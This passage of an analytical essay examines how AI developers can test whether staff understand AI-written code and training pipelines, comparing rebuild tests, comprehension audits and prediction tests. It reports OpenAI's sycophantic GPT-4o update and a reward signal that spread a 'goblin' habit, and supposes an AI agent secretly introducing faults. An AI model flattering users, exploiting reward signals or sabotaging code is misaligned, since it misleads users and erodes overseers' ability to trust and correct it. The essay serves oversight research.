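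The share of pull requests that received any human review changed much less. It stayed near 80% for pull requests without signs of AI. It was usually lower for AI-assisted ones (71% in June 2026), but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors. They separately analyzed 42 accounts that submit pull requests in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, though the June figure was 44% among repositories active throughout.

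These results fit the worry that people are paying less attention to each line. Earlier research cited by Bodkin and colleagues gives some reason to care about review. Reviewers said that understanding the change was their main difficulty, and participation in reviews predicted how many defects turned up after release.

Still, comments per line is a weak proxy for understanding, partly because pull requests have grown. Leaving out the bulk accounts, the study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request had about 370 changed lines in early 2024 and about 640 in June 2026. Comments per pull request fell only from about 1.45 to 1.10, so most of the fall in comments per line comes from longer pull requests. That is still somewhat worrying, because a longer change takes more reading, but it is different from reviewers losing interest.

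The count of changed lines also includes automatically generated files and code copied from other projects, which few reviewers would comment on. Comments may be a poor measure of what a reviewer knows, because a reviewer may have nothing to add to clean code they understand and can comment on spacing without understanding the code at all. Automated reviewers may also deal with obvious problems before a person looks at the code.

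It is hard to say how much of the fall is due to AI, because the comment rate also fell sharply on code with no sign of AI. AI may have written much of that code without leaving a trace, or reviewers may have had less time for everything. Public projects may also differ from the private code of a company such as Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither a fall in comments nor a steady rate proves how well people understand the code. They suggest using such figures to decide where to investigate further.

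### A test of the parts that stay the same

A rebuild test could miss much of what AI changes, as an invented example shows. Suppose the company extends its test from the assistant's pipeline to its whole stack, which it divides into ten components. The five engineers rebuild eight of them, including the data storage and the software that serves the assistant to customers. The organisers leave out the reward code and the scripts that prepare the training examples, because both change too often for anyone to write a stable specification. Over the past quarter, people and AI agents made 2,000 changes to the stack, but only 100 of these were to the eight components in the test.

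If the engineers pass, the company can truthfully announce that its staff rebuilt 80% of the components by hand. But the test's coverage of recent changes is only

changes to tested components / all changes = 100 / 2,000 = 5%

Suppose the company had thought before the test that somebody on its staff understood half of the changes. Even if a pass proved that people understood every change to the eight components, the expected share of changes that somebody understood would rise only to

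0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 50% = 52.5%

This assumes that passing the test gives no evidence about the other two components. In practice, passing might raise confidence in them slightly, because engineers who can rebuild eight components are probably good at their jobs.

The calculation also treats all changes as equally important, which they are not. A mistake in the data storage might ruin every later model, while many changes to the reward code might be trivial. If each change to the tested components mattered ten times as much as a change elsewhere, the test's coverage would rise to 1,000/2,900, or about 34%. Anyone who uses the number of changes to criticise a rebuild test should therefore consider what those changes do.

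Even when a rebuild test covers the right parts, its result goes out of date. If AI agents replace a randomly chosen 20% of a component's code every month, only 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the code the engineers rebuilt would still be in use after six months. The engineers might have kept up with the new code, but their earlier pass would not show it.

A supporter of the test could reply that knowing the system's stable foundations matters for recovery. If the company discovered that an AI agent had been introducing faults for months, it might have to discard the agent's work and continue from an older version without AI. It would then need people who knew the data storage and the serving software, even if those parts rarely changed. People may also be most likely to forget the parts that nobody has to work on, as happened with Fogbank.

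This is a good reason to test the stable components. But a pass would then be evidence that the company could recover from a disaster, not that its staff understand what AI has recently changed. Many recoveries also don't require a rebuild, because the company can return to a saved copy, as OpenAI did after a faulty update in April 2025.

### The sycophancy of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which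 took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. Such a signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

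Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Some invented numbers show how changes can be harmless one at a time and harmful together. Suppose a customer is wrong about something, and the model can either correct her or agree with her. The main reward signal gives the correction 0.8 and the agreement 0.6. User feedback gives the correction 0.5 and the agreement 0.8. If feedback has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the correction's lead is

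(1 − w) × (0.8 − 0.6) + w × (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.2 − 0.5w

Training favours the correction as long as w is below 0.4. Suppose two teams each propose a change that raises w by 0.25. When either change is tested alone, training still favours the correction by 0.075. With both changes, w is 0.5 and training favours the agreement by 0.05.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

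Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been looking specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give such impressions more weight.

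This was partly a failure of understanding, since nobody seems to have predicted what the combined changes would do. But several people had noticed that something was different, and the company did not act on it. Better builders might not have helped much if the company still trusted its evaluations more than its testers.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI took much longer to explain why its models had developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen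 by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of creatures became much more common, and staff investigated again. They first looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model, and one option, Nerdy, accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses contained nearly 80 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

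The standing instructions for this personality asked the model to be playful, which explained part of the difference. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so staff suspected that training was strengthening it. They used Codex, OpenAI's AI coding agent, to help compare answers the model had written during training that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

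This reward did not directly explain the goblins in other responses, because OpenAI had applied it only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Staff therefore tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggested that the habit had spread from the Nerdy responses to the others.

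OpenAI also described how the habit could reinforce itself. Training rewards some answers that happen to mention a goblin, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which strengthens the habit. When staff searched the examples for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

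OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered the training data for creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to limit these mentions.

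The goblins were mostly harmless. They were also unusually easy to trace, because staff could search for a distinctive word. The five engineers would find it harder to trace the problem if their assistant gave in to customers who were wrong. It might do so in thousands of phrasings, and the engineers would need to know the right answer to each question to count the mistakes.

### Whether being able to build the models helped

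Both incidents are evidence that people can build a model without knowing how it will behave. By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. Its staff clearly had procedural understanding of post-training, and probably a good deal of design understanding. A faithful rebuild of the April update would probably also have been sycophantic, and would have passed the same evaluations.

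But knowing the pipeline helped staff find the cause of a fault once they had noticed it. A user of ChatGPT could have spotted the goblins and might have connected them with the Nerdy personality. Finding the cause also required knowing that this personality had its own reward signal, and that later models learned from earlier models' answers. People who had built such a pipeline would know where to look for the cause.

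However, this knowledge is hard to separate from access. OpenAI's investigators had the reward scores and the training data, which no outsider had. An engineer who had never built a pipeline might have found the faulty reward signal if given the scores. The same problem arose in Anthropic's auditing game.

The goblin investigation also relied on Codex, so it does not show what OpenAI's staff could have done without AI. They could probably have made this comparison themselves, since it mostly involves searching for words and comparing scores. Other investigations may be harder to do without AI. Claude's two-hour search for the debugging setting replaced two or three days of an engineer's work. An engineer who always leaves such searches to AI may get worse at them.

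OpenAI said less about the causes of the sycophancy. It wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part", and it did not describe an experiment that separated their effects. A team that can repeat the training could train the update again without the signal from user feedback and see whether the model still flattered people. This would answer one of Woodward's what-if questions. The ability to rebuild would contribute directly to understanding here, but only if somebody already suspected the signal and changed it on purpose.

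Published incidents are not a fair sample of faults. Companies can only report faults they have noticed, and they are probably more willing to do so when they have found a cause and a remedy. This makes developers look better at tracing faults than they are. But the published record also leaves out faults that developers understood well enough to prevent, which makes their understanding look worse than it is. For example, if an engineer sees that a new reward signal will encourage flattery and removes it before training, there is no incident to report.

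Like the auditing games, the incidents include no comparison with people who could not build a model. Both faults also appeared in ordinary conversation, where millions of users could see them. If the sycophancy had affected only a rare kind of question, OpenAI might not have noticed it that weekend, or at all.

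## Tests that would show more: oral examinations, altered rebuilds and predictions

Engineers can pass a rebuild test without saying why their system works. Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which people have to explain their work without building anything. It is the main published alternative to the rebuild test.

### How a comprehension audit works

An audit examines a contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes a company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. The people who directed the work and accepted the results answer for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

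Auditors, preferably from outside the company, choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while reviewers make fewer comments per line. They study the code and records before telling the people responsible that their contribution has been chosen. The oral examination follows soon enough that no one has time to learn what they should already have known. If it doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold.

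The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last 90 minutes. Staff may use tools, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned after making the contribution. A rebuild test has no such rule, so a team can gain its understanding during the test.

Bodkin and colleagues set three tiers of required knowledge:

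- Staff need a deep understanding of the design, of how the software behaves, and of the process that led to it.
- They need to be familiar with the main findings and the analysis of results.
- They need only limited knowledge of the model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour.

The audit therefore does not require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, or to understand deep learning better than the industry in general. This is fair, because they can't be expected to know things that nobody has worked out. But the five engineers could pass with no idea why their assistant gives in to customers who are wrong. A pass would be evidence of procedural and design understanding, but hardly any evidence of behavioural understanding.

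The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, and a single critical gap means failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution until its staff can show that they understand it. If failures are repeated, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything. Staff can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

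Suppose an auditor questions a team that built software to try out many training settings and automatically promote the best resulting model. The team's leader explains the design well. When the auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the software leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could win, and the team fails the examination. A rebuild test could easily miss this gap in the team's understanding, because the team might write a new version that does leave out such runs, and it would work.

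In a second invented case, an engineer gets a strange evaluation result, reruns the evaluation and reports only the second result. Under questioning, the engineer admits to having no good reason for excluding the first. Bodkin and colleagues would pass this engineer, because they treat an error of scientific judgement as different from not understanding one's own work. That distinction is hard to apply, because someone who thinks one normal rerun proves that the first result was a fluke may also misjudge what a change to the pipeline has done.

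### How many audits a company needs

Suppose a share f of a company's contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f. If the results are independent, n contributions all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, eight audits give 1 − 0.75⁸, which is just under 90%, and nine give 92.5%. Setting the formula equal to a desired chance p and solving for n gives

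n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole number. Bodkin and colleagues give these results:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A few audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding but may well miss a rarer one. If one contribution in ten would fail an audit, the company has a 39% chance of passing nine in a row.

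The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every gap they come across. If they recognise only 60% of them, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%. Nine audits then have a 77% chance of finding a failure, and the company needs 15 to reach 90%. The audit results may also not be independent, since nine contributions from one team probably share the same weaknesses.

The same arithmetic applies to rebuild tests. If a quarter of a system's components would fail the test, a company that rebuilds one at random has only a 25% chance of finding a failure.

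### What each format can miss

People might cram for an audit or have an AI system feed them answers. To discourage this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on the short notice, the ban on AI-generated answers, and a promise that a poor result will not count against anyone's performance review. They would guard against superficial audits by using expert auditors with deep access to the company's work. These measures seem sensible, but Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has real-world experience with comprehension audits and that the grading rules are immature.

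A proposed pilot of at least 22 audits would measure whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. But if the auditors found few gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was bad at finding gaps.

People who know their work can also fail an audit. In the sugar-factory experiments, people learned to control a system without getting better at answering questions about it. An engineer may likewise have sound judgement that she cannot put into words. Bodkin and colleagues ask auditors to allow for anxiety and limited fluency in the language, but that would help with only part of this problem.

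The opposite error is to pass someone who explains well but could not do the work. Lin and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which an explanation persuades people instead of helping them find faults. They are writing about AI systems, but a confident engineer could persuade an auditor in the same way. Follow-up questions help, as the invented case of the unfinished run suggests. A rebuild test also helps, because a fluent engineer still has to produce a working assistant.

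The two formats therefore complement each other, and a company could use both. But using both would still not test behavioural understanding, and a team given generous materials could still copy. Fixing those problems requires changing the rebuild test itself. The changes below are not published designs for rebuild tests, but most borrow from published tests of something else.

### Making copying fail

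The simplest change is to withhold the code, which made reproduction much harder for the AI agents in *RECLAIM*. But an agent without the code may still pass without knowing the design. *The Code of Theseus* (2026) had AI agents rebuild 29 software libraries, with or without documents describing the requirements and architecture. The documents did not significantly change how many tests the rebuilt libraries passed, but they brought the structure significantly closer to the original. Judges who counted only passed tests could hardly have told whether an agent knew the design. They could also compare the structure with the original, but a good engineer may have sound reasons for choosing a different one.

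Organisers can also alter a requirement so that the old solution no longer works. Lin and colleagues suggest a similar unaided check for software teams, in which developers explain their reasoning before they extend a program. In a rebuild test, altering a requirement saves time. The organisers can hand over many of the old files, because copying them exactly now gives the wrong result.

A test should include some alterations that should make no difference, because otherwise an engineer could do well by predicting that every change will matter. The reconstruction test in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* includes such controls. A reader predicts an AI agent's choices when its task is changed, and the predictions are checked by running the agent again. Some of the changes are relevant, and others, such as a new colour scheme for an app, should have no effect.

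### Testing what AI has changed

To answer the objection that a test may cover the wrong parts, organisers could choose components by how recently and heavily AI has changed them. In the earlier example of a ten-component stack, 95% of recent changes were in the two components the test left out. If organisers picked a recent change at random and tested the component it belonged to, they would nearly always test one of those two. They should give extra weight to changes that could do serious damage, or the test will mostly cover trivial ones.

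Chan and colleagues propose that companies record how often AI-generated work is defective, broken down by how closely people oversaw it. A company could also use these records to focus its tests on areas where work is lightly overseen and often defective.

A component that changes every week may have no stable specification to rebuild from. In that case, the organisers could ask the team to reproduce one of the AI agent's changes by hand instead of rebuilding the whole component. The team would get the version from before the agent's work and the request that the agent received. Comparing the two results would show whether the team had noticed the decisions that the request had left to the agent.

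### Asking for predictions

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, distinguish three levels of knowing part of a training method: describing it, implementing it, and anticipating its effect on a training run. An audit mostly tests whether people can describe the part, and a rebuild whether they can implement it. Asking people to predict the effect before anyone measures it tests whether they can anticipate it, as the students' choices between pairs of wheels did.

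Zhao and colleagues tested AI models on 682 real training runs. A model saw the first 20% of a run's curve, along with its settings, description and code, and predicted the rest. The score compares its error with that of a naive forecast, which just repeats the last value seen:

skill = 1 − (error of the prediction / error of the naive forecast)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than the naive forecast scores 0.

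Their results show that people could pass a badly designed prediction test without understanding much. On pretraining runs, whose curves are smooth, the best AI model scored 0.70, and a program that only extends curves, with no information about the experiment, scored 0.66. On noisier reward curves, the best model scored 0.43 and the best curve-extending program scored 0.13.

It is therefore better to ask about changes whose effects are not yet visible. Zhao and colleagues also trained pairs of small models that differed only in one code change, which took effect after the first 20% of the run. Two AI models read a description of the change and correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the time was right in only 46% of pairs. But every pair involved the same change, so one correct belief was enough for a perfect score. A test for engineers should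 include several different changes.

A prediction test should also measure more than whether each answer is right or wrong. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) checks whether AI models rank ideas correctly and whether they get the direction and size of each effect right. Engineers should also state how confident they are, because an engineer who knows that she is guessing can ask for more testing before a release. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predictions about experiments in the natural sciences, found that human experts were good at judging which outcomes they could predict.

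### A worked example

Suppose the company hires new people to compare its assistant's answers and trains a new reward model on their preferences. For most answers, the new score is twice the old one plus three. The five engineers must rebuild the pipeline to work with this reward model. They receive the pretrained model, the raw training conversations, the new reward model, a sample of the preferences it was trained on, a two-page description and the old configuration file, but not the old code.

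The configuration file is a trap. It lists β, the strength of the drift penalty, as 0.05. With the new scores, training maximises

average of (2r + 3) − β × KL = 2 × [average of r − (β/2) × KL] + 3

Doubling the whole expression in brackets and adding three does not change which weights are best. But the new expression has β/2 where the old one had β, so the engineers must raise β from 0.05 to 0.10 to keep the same balance. Before the test, the organisers check that an assistant built with the old value fails the evaluations, so that the test can detect copying.

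One part of the test covers a change that an AI agent made last month, when it rewrote the filter that removes near-duplicate conversations from the training data. The engineers taking the test had approved the change. On the first morning, before they can learn anything from the rebuild, the organisers show them 20 conversations, ten of which the new filter removes, and ask which ones it removes.

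The engineers write down their other predictions before the first training run. The scoring sheet, with invented results, might look like this:

| Kind of understanding | Task | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Build a working pipeline without the old code | Within two percentage points of the old assistant on the evaluations | Met: 1.2 points below |
| Design | Choose β and give the reason | About 0.10, with a correct reason | Met |
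| Design | Predict how far the model will drift if β stays at 0.05, and what happens if the organisers add another three to every reward | "Further" and "no change" | Met |
| Design | Say which of 20 conversations the AI-written filter removes | At least 17 right | Not met: 11 right |
| Behavioural | Predict how often the new assistant will give in to customers who are wrong | Skill of at least 0.5 | Not met: 0.18 |

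The behavioural score comes from three subjects, with 200 test questions on each:

| Subject | Old assistant gave in | Engineers' prediction | New assistant gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Deliveries | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| Warranties | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The engineers' errors are 5, 3 and 10 points, or 18 in total. Repeating the old assistant's rates would have given errors of 20, 2 and 0, or 22 in total, so the engineers' skill is 1 − 18/22, or 0.18. They saw from the sample of preferences that the new raters liked agreement, but not that this mattered mainly for refunds. Small differences should count for little, because with 200 questions chance alone can easily move a rate by two or three points.

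An ordinary rebuild test would have recorded only the first row, and the engineers would have passed. The full sheet shows that they understand the drift penalty well but know almost nothing about the filter they approved, since guessing would have got about ten conversations right. The company should keep the rows separate, because a total of three out of five would not show what the engineers failed to understand.

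### Costs and limits

If the rebuild takes the five engineers two weeks, it uses about 400 hours of their time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that their pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of staff time, or about 52 hours per audit. One rebuild would therefore take as much working time as seven or eight audits, not counting the organisers' work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives some idea of how much time and computing the rest would take. It compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. The scoring sheet also needs extra training runs to find out what happens when β stays at 0.05 or every reward rises by three. Each of these runs needs repeating, since runs with the same settings can differ.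 A company could afford this for a model with a billion weights but not for a leading model, so it would have to run the test on a small model and hope that the findings also apply to larger ones.

*TasteVal* also suggests a way to save staff time. Its experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but a separate AI agent wrote all the code. A company could let its engineers make every decision and have an agent write the code. This would lose most of the evidence about procedural understanding. The agent might also quietly correct a mistake, such as a penalty with the wrong sign, and the engineers would then get credit for knowledge they lack.

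If a company repeats a test, people will be tempted to prepare for it. If the organisers double the rewards every year, engineers will learn to double β without learning why. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret for a related reason, so that nobody can find or train on the answers. But new alterations take time to design and make one year's results hard to compare with the next year's. Chan and colleagues point out that comparisons over time are already difficult in experiments with people, because people's skills vary and their performance is harder to reproduce than an AI's.

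A more basic limit of prediction tests is that even experts often predict wrongly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described pairs of competing research ideas to 25 specialists in language technology and asked which idea had worked better. Five specialists judged each of the 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing at random. Predicting the effect of a change to one's own pipeline should be easier than judging someone else's idea, but a team that fails a prediction test may still be no worse at predicting than other teams.

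This is especially true of behaviour, since researchers still disagree about the causes of emergent misalignment, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes. A company that had to predict such effects before release might never release anything. This is presumably one reason Bodkin and colleagues exempt the causes of model behaviour. A company could record its engineers' predictions without making them a condition of passing. It would then at least know how much its staff can foresee and whether they are improving.

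In the behavioural row, the organisers also tell the engineers which fault to look for by asking how often the assistant gives in. To test whether the engineers would notice a fault by themselves, the organisers would have to plant one without revealing it, as Anthropic did in its auditing game.
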